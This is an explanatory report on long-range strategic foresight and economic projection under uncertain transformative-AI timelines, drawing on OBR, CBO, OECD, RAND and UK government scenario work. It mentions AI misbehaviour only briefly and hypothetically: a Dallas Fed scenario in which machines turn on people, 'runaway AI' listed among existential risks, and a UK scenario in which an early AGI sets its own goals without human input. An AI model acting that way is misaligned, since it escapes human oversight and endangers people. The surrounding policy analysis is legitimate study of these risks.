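# Long-range strategic foresight for transformative AI

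## What strategic foresight is and why AI timelines trouble it

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures in order to improve present decisions. Governments practise it because many of their decisions outlast them. Pension rules, school curricula, power lines and warships affect people for decades, so their planners have to make assumptions about the world they will operate in. OECD OPSI's *Futures and foresight*, a guide for public servants from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, points out that every policy rests on such assumptions, stated or unstated.

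Artificial intelligence (AI) strains strategic foresight because its general direction is clearer than its timing or effects. Systems keep getting more capable, and companies keep spending more to improve them. But informed people disagree by decades about when AI might match people at most work. It is also unclear how fast AI would improve from there, where the process would stop, and what it would do to a society.

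Most public foresight work happens in a foresight unit, a standing team in a government or international body. OECD's *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance* (2021) names several, including Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, Estonia's Foresight Centre and Finland's Sitra. Canada's unit, Policy Horizons, had lasted through several administrations, which is partly why the UK government's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) picked Canada as a case.

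The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, updated in October 2025, gives a fair idea of the daily work. Staff scan for weak signals, which are small or surprising developments that might later form a pattern. They also collect trends, train officials and build scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test plans and usually given no probability. A common method is to pick two critical uncertainties (factors that matter greatly but whose course is unknown), draw them as crossed axes and write a story for each of the four quadrants. In the guide's example, one axis is whether the UK leads or follows in innovation, and the other is whether nations are open or closed. Officials then test a policy in all four worlds. A plan to recruit foreign scientists might do well in both open worlds but fail in the closed ones,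 and its designers would learn that it needs a fallback.

Every such study has a planning horizon, the year to which it looks ahead. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* has a horizon of 2050. It describes 25 disruptions that might occur between 2030 and 2050, which the OECD says are hypothetical developments, not predictions.

### Foresight and forecasting

A forecast attaches a probability to a defined event. For example, a forecaster might give a 20 per cent chance that an AI system will pass a named test before 1 January 2030, and by that date it will be clear whether one has. Foresight starts from a plan and examines how it would fare in several different futures. The OECD's *Strategic foresight* defines foresight as the analysis of plausible futures and explicitly states that it does not aim to predict a single one.

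*Invitation à la prospective* (de Jouvenel, 2004), a short book by the director of the Paris group Futuribles, gives the fullest argument for keeping the two apart. De Jouvenel argues that forecasters rely on precedent, analogy and extrapolation. Their favourite tool is the econometric model, a set of equations describing how some variables have moved together in the past. Projecting these equations forward works only if the part of the world they describe keeps its internal rules, with no threshold beyond which those rules change, and nothing left out of the model disrupts it. Even then, the results are only as good as the modeller's assumptions, however scientific the equations look.

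De Jouvenel therefore distinguishes scenarios from variants, which matters a good deal for AI. Suppose a finance ministry projects its pension bill with economic growth at 1, 1.5 and 2 per cent a year. De Jouvenel would call the results variants, even if the ministry calls them scenarios, because they all describe the same economy doing a little better or worse. A real alternative would have a different structure. If software did most office work, for example, the ministry would have to ask who still pays contributions and what a working life means, which it would not need to ask if only the growth rate changed.

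His criticism is aimed at forecasts that extrapolate trends, though, and it applies less well to judgemental forecasts, in which people put odds on single events, including breaks in trend. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) describe the disagreement between scenario planners and forecasters. Scenario planners hold that there are too many possible futures to judge anything beyond plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate odds and so turn vague uncertainty into measurable risk. Tetlock and Scoblic want to combine the two methods because each covers a weakness of the other. A minister cannot tell from a scenario whether to worry about it more than about other scenarios, and a probability covers only a narrow question that somebody worded carefully in advance.

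*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a joint proposal from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes how scenario planning and forecasting could work together. Analysts write scenarios in the usual way, then identify the forces that drive each one and the signals that would show those forces at work. They turn the signals into questions with a definite answer and a date, and keep the questions whose answers would tell them most. Forecasters then assign probabilities to these questions. The analysts revise the scenarios as the probabilities change and the questions resolve, and they re-examine their assumptions when a result surprises them. This is a sensible division of labour, but the analysts still choose the scenarios, so the method produces no questions about futures they haven't imagined.

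### The American and the French traditions

Modern foresight developed in two places after the Second World War, one of them the United States. In de Jouvenel's account, the American line began when the air force gave the Douglas Aircraft company a research project on future conflict. The project became the RAND Corporation in 1948. There Olaf Helmer, Theodore Gordon and Herman Kahn led the development of most of the formal methods, including scenarios and the Delphi method, which questions a panel of experts over several rounds. Kahn, who wrote *On Thermonuclear War*, applied such thinking to a kind of war that nobody had fought. The oil company Shell later brought scenarios into business planning.

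RAND's own researchers later rejected prediction as the aim of long-range work. Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) describes a RAND book on the next hundred years in which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes dismiss as unanswerable the question of what the future will bring. They combine narrative scenarios with quantitative decision methods and study the long-term implications of what people do today.

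The French line, *la prospective*, had more humanist and social motives. Gaston Berger revived the word in 1957, and Bertrand de Jouvenel founded a group in 1960 to study what he called *futuribles*, or possible futures. Both held that the future is open and that people partly make it, so a study should cover the futures people want as well as those that might happen to them. Futuribles' *Qu’est ce que la prospective ?* includes Michel Godet's 1997 definition of *la prospective* as using possible and desirable futures to inform present action.

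French practitioners also contributed the term "heavy trend" (*tendance lourde*), which Godet defines as a movement that has lasted long enough for an analyst to foresee its course. *Qu'est-ce qu'une tendance lourde ?*, a note from IWEPS, the statistics and foresight institute of the Belgian region of Wallonia, gives the decline of religious practice in Belgium as an example. It treats the ageing of Wallonia's population up to 2040 as a stronger kind of trend, one that nobody can avoid or control within that period. English-speaking practitioners talk more of megatrends, which are large, slow changes, such as ageing, that they expect to persist for decades. The terms overlap, but according to IWEPS a heavy trend must have a long record and can be confined to one sector, whereas a megatrend must have wide effects and can be recent.

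Seeds of change are early signs that are easily missed. Pierre Massé, who ran France's planning commission, told planners in 1962 to look for signs that are tiny now but could have immense consequences. A rupture, which English-language writers usually call a discontinuity, is a change that breaks a trend, or the relations between trends, faster than institutions can adjust. De Jouvenel traces ruptures to thresholds, inventions, newcomers who ignore old habits, and people who set out to change the rules. His history of uranium shows how quickly a rupture can develop. A French industrial encyclopedia of 1935 recorded that the metal had no uses. Physicists established in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible, a reactor ran in 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945.

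AI fits under all of these headings at once. Growth in computing power and investment behaves like a heavy trend. The use of AI systems to help build their successors looks like a seed of change. If machines took over most office work within a few years, that would be a rupture. A foresight unit that files AI under "technology trends" has already chosen to treat it as a trend rather than a seed of change or a rupture.

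### What exactly is supposed to arrive

Much of the disagreement over AI timelines is about definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, sorts through these definitions. It synthesizes other people's work, and language models drafted most of the prose, which RAND's researchers checked. The review is therefore more useful for how it organizes the definitions than for any new data.

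Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. RAND's definition is similar but refers to economically valuable work in general. Some writers compare AI with a typical worker, others with the best professional in each field. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten mental faculties against a well-educated adult, and in 2025 they gave GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, whose 2016 definition also allowed comparison with the agricultural revolution. Modellers often take it to mean a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

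An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, given as a date or a probability distribution over dates. The estimate depends heavily on how that level is described. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, two descriptions that sound fairly similar produced median dates 69 years apart.

Sarma and colleagues clarify the question by splitting arrival into three stages. Capability arrives when a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment arrives when widely used products and workflows incorporate it. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states are large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly transformation. In RAND's example, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect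 on labour until 2045 may both be right.

The gap can be wider than that. Two analysts might both expect the capability in 2030 but disagree about when it will transform the economy. One expects transformation between 2050 and 2070, because productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. The other expects it in 2033. He argues that factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas software reaches customers over the internet at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system could help with its own introduction. The analysts share a timeline for AGI but differ by roughly two to four decades on the date of transformation, which is what a labour ministry cares about. Neither precedent settles the argument, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital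 around one, and electric motors could not help factory owners adopt them, as a capable AI system might.

The stage a planner should watch depends on the policy. Security planners have to watch the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it widely. Labour and education planners can wait somewhat longer and track what happens in the economy.

### Foreseeable but uncertain

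Planners can foresee the direction of change in AI, but not its date, speed, end point or social effect. Population ageing is more predictable because nearly everyone who will be old in 2040 is alive today, so a pension planner knows its direction, date and pace fairly well.

The evidence on AI's direction is decent. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat the agreement between independent methods as a strengthening signal. I would discount it a little, because forecasters read the same news and each other's work, and a shift in their opinions partly reflects the forecasters themselves. Firmer evidence comes from trends in computing hardware, large investments, and the regular improvement in performance as developers used more computation. Even so, RAND's analysis largely assumes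 that this course continues. The field has been through "winters" of stalled progress before, and a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could bring another.

The speed, end point and social effect of the transition are much harder to forecast. Tom Davidson's model of AI-assisted research suggests that going from systems that help researchers slightly to systems that replace them might take a few years, but the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how readily machines can substitute for people. Forecasters have even less evidence about the end point and the social effect.

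Planners call this deep uncertainty, a situation in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. AI fits all three parts of this definition. Some modellers compare computers with the brain, while others extend trends or poll their colleagues. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. Two officials who accept the same forecast may also weigh a security risk against a gain in innovation differently.

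AI systems have kept advancing while people argue about timelines. Four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days between mid-November and mid-December 2025. The research group METR tracks the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a task horizon of nearly five hours at a 50 per cent success rate. In February 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-5.3-Codex had been instrumental in its own creation. Sarma and colleagues collected this evidence, which by October 2026 is a lower bound because newer models have overtaken the ones it describes. The evidence also concerns capability, the first of RAND's stages, and METR's estimates come mainly from software tasks.

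### The planner's difficulty

The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* notes that departments often make decisions that affect people for decades, while forecasts from past trends assume that the world will stay broadly the same. Long-term plans usually need some version of what this report calls the slow-structure assumption, which is that the deep features of a society change gradually enough for planners to project them or hold them fixed. This assumption has been fairly reliable, and nobody could estimate the cost of a pension without it.

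The wide range of AI timelines makes it hard to plan decades ahead. A worker who is 25 in 2026 turns 67 in 2068, and a child who starts school at five in 2026 leaves at eighteen in 2039. Power grids and defence programmes run on similar timescales. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, said in early 2026 that AGI was one to four years away, when that child would still be in primary school. The 2023 survey of researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, when the child will be 26, which left considerable probability for the second half of the century.

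A ministry cannot simply plan for the average of those dates. A curriculum designed that way might suit neither an early arrival of transformative AI nor a late one, and a substation or a submarine is hard to redesign halfway through construction. Officials also cannot wait for the experts to agree, because they have to decide on contribution rates, building contracts and teacher-training places in the meantime.

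## Long-term trend studies and economic projections

Most officials who set contribution rates and sign building contracts rely on two kinds of document for their view of the next thirty years, rather than making their own. A trend report is a broad survey of where the world is heading, usually written by a foresight unit, a defence ministry or an intelligence service. A long-run economic projection is narrower, and is made by economists at a budget office or an international body who calculate output, tax and debt several decades ahead. Both rely heavily on the slow-structure assumption, and AI has so far played only a small part in either.

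### How a trend study is built

Analysts usually start by choosing a handful of megatrends, often including ageing, a warming climate and Asia's growing economic weight. They then project the trends that change slowly enough to project, above all population. A demographer takes the number of people of each age and sex, applies a death rate to each group, adds expected births and net migration, moves everyone up a year, and repeats the calculation until the planning horizon. Analysts project capital and productivity next, mostly by extending past averages. They vary politics and technology only at the end, in scenarios that share the same ageing population but differ in how well countries cooperate and which of them gets ahead.

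The best-known example is *Global Trends 2040* (2021), from the US National Intelligence Council. The Council began with four "structural forces" (demography, the environment, economics and technology), which it picked partly because it thought it could project them with reasonable confidence. It then considered how societies, states and the international system might respond, and finished with five scenarios, none of them driven mainly by AI. In these scenarios, democracies revive, the world drifts without leadership, the United States and China compete but keep trading, the world splits into self-reliant blocs, or a food crisis pushes countries into joint action. The government has since closed the Council's Global Trends team.

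The technology chapter covers AI alongside biotechnology and new materials. The Council expected AI applications to improve almost every part of life by 2040, from health care to crop yields. It also defined artificial general intelligence, and a short passage on existential risks lists runaway AI with engineered pandemics and nuclear war. However, the Council did not factor these possibilities into its chapters on population and the economy.

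The Council was writing before the release of ChatGPT, but two reports from 2024 still classify AI in much the same way. *Global Trends to 2040* (2024), by the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a joint foresight network of the EU institutions, covers AI under technology, one of several trends that also include geopolitics, demography and climate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055* (2024) lists six drivers of change and places AI under technological advances and connectivity.

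*España 2050* (2021), produced by the Spanish government's foresight office with more than a hundred experts, examines nine national challenges and sets targets for 2050. Many of the targets are based on what the leading European economies had already achieved. In the terms of the French tradition, the study covers a desirable future as well as a probable one. It treats AI mainly as a technology that Spanish firms should adopt to become more productive, and as a source of automation for which workers will need training. The targets for catching up with the leading economies assume that those economies will still be recognisable in 2050.

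Giving each trend its own chapter makes these reports easy to use, but it hides how one trend can change the implications of another. Ageing is a worry because there will be fewer workers for each pensioner. If machines did much of the work, the problem could instead be too few jobs, and the demography chapter's conclusions would need rewriting even though its figures were correct.

### From population to GDP

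Economic projections are more explicit, so the place of AI in them is easier to measure. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from the UK's independent budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), looks fifty years ahead. It starts from the official population projection, in which the UK peaks at just under 73 million people in the mid-2050s and the median age rises from 40 to 49 by 2075. The OBR then estimates how many people of each age will work. For example, it expects participation among those aged 65 to 69 to rise from under 30 per cent to nearly 45 per cent by the mid-2040s. It holds the working week at about 32 hours to calculate total hours worked, then multiplies that total by output per hour.

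Growth in output per hour has two parts. Capital deepening means that each hour of work has more equipment, software and infrastructure behind it. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the efficiency with which people and capital combine, and it covers technology, knowledge and skill. In growth rates, the projection comes down to one line:

GDP growth ≈ growth in hours worked + capital deepening + TFP growth

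The Office for Budget Responsibility assumes that total factor productivity eventually grows at 1 per cent a year, that business capital adds 0.4 points, and that government capital adds between 0.1 and 0.2. Labour productivity growth therefore settles at about 1.5 per cent a year. Since the population barely changes over the whole period, GDP growth averages about the same.

AI enters the baseline through total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth rises from 0.8 to 1 per cent over ten years. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) attributes this rise to the fading of Brexit's effects and a growing effect from AI, but gives no separate figure for either. In earlier work on productivity, it estimated AI's contribution at 0.2 percentage points a year over the next decade, with alternatives ranging from less than 0.1 to 0.8.

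OBR's alternative scenarios stay close to the historical record. In the higher-productivity scenario, TFP grows at 1.3 per cent a year, as it did in the decades before the financial crisis, and GDP is almost 17 per cent above the baseline by 2075. One reason for including this scenario is that AI could have a larger effect. In the lower-productivity scenario, the slump since 2009 continues and GDP ends up about 35 per cent below the baseline. OBR considered basing a still more optimistic case on the post-war boom, but noted that the conditions of that period were historically specific. The higher-productivity scenario raises productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, half the highest estimate OBR cites for AI alone. That estimate covers a decade and the scenario covers fifty years, so the two do not contradict each other, but the scenario does not show what would happen if the high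 estimate were right and the effect lasted.

The OBR also considers an illustrative scenario in which AI reduces wages and salaries from 40 per cent of GDP, their baseline share, to 20 per cent by 2075, while profits rise by the same amount. Because the UK taxes wages at an average effective rate of 46 per cent and profits at 27 per cent, the Treasury loses 19 pence on each pound that shifts from wages to profits, or nearly 4 per cent of GDP in total. The scenario keeps GDP at its baseline level. The OBR models higher growth separately, although it warns that AI could raise growth and reduce labour income together. An economy that halved the wage share by automating work would probably also produce more.

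### A tenth of a point

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, includes in its baseline an extra 0.1 percentage points a year of total factor productivity growth from AI over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). CBO has published no figure for later years. It projects that economic growth will average 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). In its budget outlook, CBO (2026) presents this as a balance between wider use of generative AI, which speeds up productivity growth, and an ageing population, which slows the growth of the workforce.

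Some people think 0.1 is too low. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, said he would include a bigger boost if he were writing a forecast now, though he doubted anybody could know, Columbia Gorge News reported. At about the time CBO published, Trump administration officials were projecting 3 to 4 per cent growth for 2026, according to the reporters Lawder and Cowan. Even that would be an unusually good year for the American economy, but well within its post-war experience.

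CBO has tested how sensitive its debt projections are to faster or slower growth. In its 2025 projections, federal debt reached 156 per cent of GDP by 2055, but only 113 per cent if annual productivity growth were half a percentage point higher. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) presents the faster-growth case as an AI scenario. Dynan and colleagues describe the exercise more generally, as an analysis of changes in economic conditions, and use it to build their own AI scenarios.

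In the first scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to TFP growth in the business sector, and everybody's income rises in proportion. GDP is about 5 per cent higher after ten years and 16 per cent higher after thirty. Federal debt after thirty years is 39 points of GDP lower than it would otherwise be, offsetting roughly half of the rise that CBO projects. However, 30 of those 39 points appear only because spending grows more slowly than the economy. For instance, existing pensioners' benefits follow prices, so they would fall behind workers' incomes. Congress has generally kept revenue and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes stable as a share of GDP, and if it did so again, much of the reduction in debt would disappear. OBR found the same in Britain, where its higher-productivity scenario cuts debt by around 120 per cent of GDP by 2075 if governments restrain spending,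 but by very little if spending stays constant as a share of the economy.

The fourth scenario in the American paper by Dynan and colleagues comes closest to what people fear from AI. Total factor productivity grows a percentage point faster, employment falls by 6 per cent, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Dynan and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios because they find the task exceedingly difficult. They present the job losses as gradual and say that faster change would be more disruptive.

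A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, identifies the growth rate as by far the largest influence on projected deficits. It also lists five things that could reduce the benefit of faster growth: longer lives, support for displaced workers, a shift of income from labour to capital, higher interest rates, and an AI arms race. A budget office that misjudges AI therefore has to correct several assumptions at once, and some of the corrections move the projected deficit in opposite directions.

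### Six scenarios without AI

The OECD's long-run scenarios cover the longest period and have the least to do with AI. Guillemette (2025), in *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation*, explains that the latest edition models 139 countries and extends the horizon from 2060 to 2100. In the baseline scenario, growth in the world's potential output slows from about 2.9 per cent a year now to 2.1 per cent in the early 2040s and about 1.3 per cent in the second half of the century. Growth slows because the working-age population grows less quickly and emerging economies have less room to catch up as they gradually approach the productivity of the leading economies.

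All six scenarios in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (2025) vary the energy transition, its costs and the damage from climate change, but none varies AI. The OECD is open about this choice of subject. Deep uncertainty can't be the reason for leaving AI out, because the climate scenarios are also deeply uncertain. Warming reduces world output by nearly 9 per cent by 2100 with a median estimate of climate damage, and by 36 per cent with a high estimate. The OECD used both estimates in the same model. It could treat AI in a similar way, though economists have much less research on which to base the estimates.

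*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a short note by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plots American GDP per person since 1870 and extends the line to 2050 in four ways. The first continues the historical trend of about 1.9 per cent a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which raises GDP per person in 2050 by only a few thousand dollars. The other two assume a "singularity", in which AI passes human intelligence and improves itself at an increasing rate. In one, scarcity ends and the line rises steeply. In the other, machines turn on people and the line drops to zero with human extinction.

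Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for giving either extreme much weight. They attached no probabilities to the extremes and did not explain what a central bank should do differently. The note's chart usefully puts the ordinary path and the breaks on the same axes, so readers can see that the argument over 0.1 or 0.3 points is about lines that nearly touch.

### What a break does to the arithmetic

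Suppose a finance ministry plans 25 years ahead and expects GDP to grow by 1.5 per cent a year. GDP then multiplies by 1.015²⁵, or 1.45. If growth instead jumps to 10 per cent after year 10, GDP multiplies by 1.015¹⁰ × 1.10¹⁵. The table gives the result for several paths, with starting GDP set at 1.

| Growth over 25 years | GDP at the end |
|---|---|
| 1.5% throughout | 1.45 |
| 1.6% throughout (an extra 0.1 points) | 1.49 |
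| 2% throughout | 1.64 |
| 2.3% throughout (an extra 0.8 points) | 1.77 |
| 1.5%, then 10% after year 20 | 2.17 |
| 1.5%, then 10% after year 10 | 4.85 |
| 10% throughout | 10.83 |

Official projections fall in the first four rows. If a ministry planned for annual growth of 1.5 per cent and got 2 per cent, the economy would be 13 per cent larger than expected after 25 years, and the ministry would have had 25 annual budgets in which to adjust. Few long-term plans fail because of an error of that size.

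Once the ministry allows for a break, the date matters more than the ordinary growth rate. Moving the break by one year replaces a year of 1.5 per cent growth with a year of 10 per cent growth, or the reverse, which changes final GDP by about 8 per cent. A two-year error in the date changes it by about 17 per cent, more than a half-point error in the ordinary growth rate would over the whole 25 years.

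Averaging does not help, as with the dates in AI timelines. Suppose the ministry's economists see a 10 per cent chance of the break after year 10 and a 90 per cent chance of no break. The average multiple is 1.79, equivalent to steady growth of about 2.4 per cent, which resembles neither future. A median forecast leaves out the 10 per cent chance altogether. CBO (2026) explains that the agency tries to put its projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its small figure for AI is compatible with a real chance of a much larger one. People who cite the figure as official evidence that AI will not matter are reading too much into it.

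The 10 per cent rate is only an illustration. China grew at nearly that pace for about three decades by catching up with richer countries, but no large economy at the technological frontier has sustained it for long. The case that AI could produce that rate at the frontier rests on contested models of accelerating growth. Growth could also fall sharply. The OBR models this by assuming a major economic shock every nine years, roughly the rate in recent decades. It doesn't model a sudden improvement, because it has no recent record to calibrate one on.

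### The case for slow structures

Trend analysts and budget offices have good reasons for their methods. The French historian Fernand Braudel gave the classic statement of those reasons in a 1958 essay on the *longue durée* (long duration). He distinguished the short timescale of events, the medium timescale of economic cycles, and a much longer one on which geography, farming methods, trade routes and habits of thought last for centuries. In his account, people living through a revolution notice the events, but most of what shapes their lives belongs to the longest timescale and continues through the revolution. A planner who accepts this will be wary of claims that everything is about to change.

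Population is the clearest modern case of a slow-moving trend. Demographers speak of momentum because the ages of people already alive largely determine how many will retire or have children over the next few decades. Even a sharp change in behaviour alters the population slowly. In the higher-population scenario from the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), more babies are born, but none starts work for at least 16 years, so for a long time the UK has more people to support and hardly any more workers.

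New technologies have been slow to change economies. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, well over a decade after the first central power stations opened. At first, factory owners used one big motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then lay out the floor in the order of the work. That often required a new building, though the old one usually had years of use left. Computers followed a similar course. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

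Dynan and colleagues cite work by the economist Charles Jones, who found that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as major new technologies arrived. On this evidence, electricity and computing sustained growth but did not raise its rate. A budget office that assumes roughly the same of AI is relying on the only long data series it has. The OBR makes a similar point about labour's share of UK income, which has stayed near 55 per cent since the mid-1980s, throughout the computer revolution.

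Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products by users, and their spread through an economy. Methods can improve very quickly, but different constraints slow each later stage. Making products reliable takes experience in the settings where people use them. In fields where errors can do serious harm, such as medicine, safety requirements and regulation slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested the tool, it missed two thirds of cases. Organisations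 must also change their procedures, contracts and training, which they can do only as fast as people adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

Public opinion may be another brake. In a 2025 Pew survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

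Productivity data do not yet contradict this view. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, reports a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. That measure rose by just 0.07 per cent over the four quarters to early 2026. This is good evidence that AI had not transformed American productivity by then, but weak evidence about the next decade, because the same statistics would also have shown very little effect from electricity in 1899.

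### What AI might speed up

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that, even if their history is right, AI could do much of the work that delayed the adoption of earlier technologies. In 1900, factory owners had to learn what electric motors were good for, engineers had to design new layouts, managers had to retrain workers, and somebody had to pay for new buildings. All of this except paying for the buildings is largely cognitive work. If AI systems became good at such work in general, they could write the software that connects a new tool to an old database, redraft procedures, train staff individually and look for better ways to organise the operation.

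Other delays consist of waiting. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI-designed treatment improves five-year survival has to wait five years or find a substitute measure that regulators will accept. Concrete has to set, power lines need permits, legislatures have to vote, and patients have to decide whom they trust. More intelligence may shorten some of these delays by finding a better test or a simpler design, but it does not eliminate them. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much of the time past technologies took to spread was spent thinking and how much was spent waiting, and historians have not measured diffusion in those terms.

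Adoption can also speed up because people accept more risk, whether or not the technology has become more reliable. A government that feared falling behind a rival might relax its rules, and a new company with no old buildings or procedures could take customers from established firms that adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where one organisation can block or delay adoption, as a medical regulator can, and weaker where competitors can bypass that organisation.

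The steady growth that Jones found over 150 years would also be a poor guide to what came next if machines could replace people in nearly all cognitive work. Throughout that period, machines took over particular tasks while people remained necessary for the rest, including research. The OBR acknowledges that labour's share of income would fall lastingly only if generative AI differed significantly from earlier general-purpose technologies. It cites Lukasz Drozd and Marina Tavares's suggestion that AI might differ because earlier technologies mostly automated work that was already heavily mechanised, and AI does not have to.

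Britain's long-run productivity trend has broken before. In the OBR's figures, output per hour fell slightly between 1761 and 1800, then grew by 0.5 per cent a year from 1801 to 1830 and by 1.2 per cent a year from 1831 to 1859. A planner who projected the eighteenth-century trend would have missed the industrial revolution, which is the benchmark for transformative AI. But growth took two generations to reach even the rate that the OBR now considers modest. The episode is evidence both that deep structures change and that the largest change on record was slow enough for institutions to see it coming, though many of them did not cope well.

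### What stays slow and what need not

Only some of the figures in long-run projections would still hold after a rapid transition to transformative AI. The most reliable is the projected number of older people, which only a catastrophe or a dramatic extension of life would change much. Much of the housing and many of the roads, dams and power lines that will be in use in 2050 also exist already, and the climate will keep responding to gases that people have already emitted.

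Projections of total population are less certain than they seem. The OBR's projection of the UK population in the early 2070s fell by around 10 million between its 2024 and 2026 editions because the statistics office lowered its assumptions about births and migration, for reasons unrelated to AI. Birth rates and migration can change within a few years, and a large change in the demand for labour would probably affect migration first. A change in birth rates would take nearly two decades to affect the number of UK-born workers.

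Laws and institutions are harder to classify as slow or fast to change. Constitutions, treaties and accrued pension rights last for decades in ordinary times because changing them takes broad agreement, but governments have suspended or rewritten such commitments within months during wars and financial crises. These commitments change slowly only when nobody has an urgent reason to change them, and a rapid AI transition might create one.

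Of the variables in long-term projections, the economic ones are the least reliably slow to change. Productivity growth, the wage share, retirement ages, interest rates and electricity demand have often changed gradually, but mainly because technology and organisation did. Nothing constrains them the way the ages of people already alive constrain future population. A projection that fixes them for fifty years therefore assumes ordinary technical change, even when it reports them as precisely as population.

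The items that governments care about most depend on both groups. The OBR projects that spending on the state pension will rise from 5 to around 9 per cent of GDP by 2075. The number of pensioners behind that estimate is fairly secure, but the cost per pensioner depends on the "triple lock", which raises pensions each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 per cent. If AI raised GDP quickly while wages stagnated, pensions could fall as a share of GDP, but so would the taxes on wages that help to pay for them. The OBR also expects health spending to reach 13 per cent of GDP by 2075, partly because it assumes that productivity in health care will keep growing more slowly than in the rest of the economy. Without that extra cost pressure, which better technology could remove, health spending would reach only about 9 per cent with the same number of old people.

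## Scenario studies of AI by governments and research institutes

Budget offices' long-term projections mostly assume steady technical progress and concentrate on how the population will change. AI scenario studies instead describe several courses that AI could take over the next few years and what each would mean for jobs, security and relations between states. These studies can help fill in what the long-term projections leave out, although the British and OECD ones stop at 2030.

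Britain's Government Office for Science has published two sets of AI scenarios and explained how it made them. Officials wrote the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, but published it only in April 2025. The second, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), updated the first in June 2026 because AI systems, investment and geopolitics had all changed a great deal.

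### From 32 combinations to five

The 2023 team first collected 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and hard to predict, such as whether AI systems would start to improve themselves, how scarce computing power would be, and how much conflict there would be worldwide. It then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would control access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed.

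For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems improve gradually and act only on request, under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of AGI (which the team defined as human-level or better at most cognitive tasks) acts without human input and sets its own goals. The team acknowledged that using only two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistically simple, but it kept the number of combinations manageable.

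Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 possible worlds. The team checked which outcomes could plausibly coexist and cut the list to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and the team wrote these up as full narratives. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", for example, technology companies automate a lot of work and face a strong public backlash. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than investors hoped.

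The Government Office for Science left largely benign futures out of its scenarios for two reasons. It wanted to test policies under difficult conditions, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which the scenarios exclude.

### Testing one pair of outcomes

Morphological analysis is the method used to narrow the 32 scenarios to 13. An analyst lists the possible outcomes of each uncertainty, treats a scenario as one choice from each list, and discards any scenario whose outcomes contradict each other. Judging five outcomes at once is hard, so the analyst checks them two at a time. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, each with four combinations of extremes, so there are 40 combinations to check.

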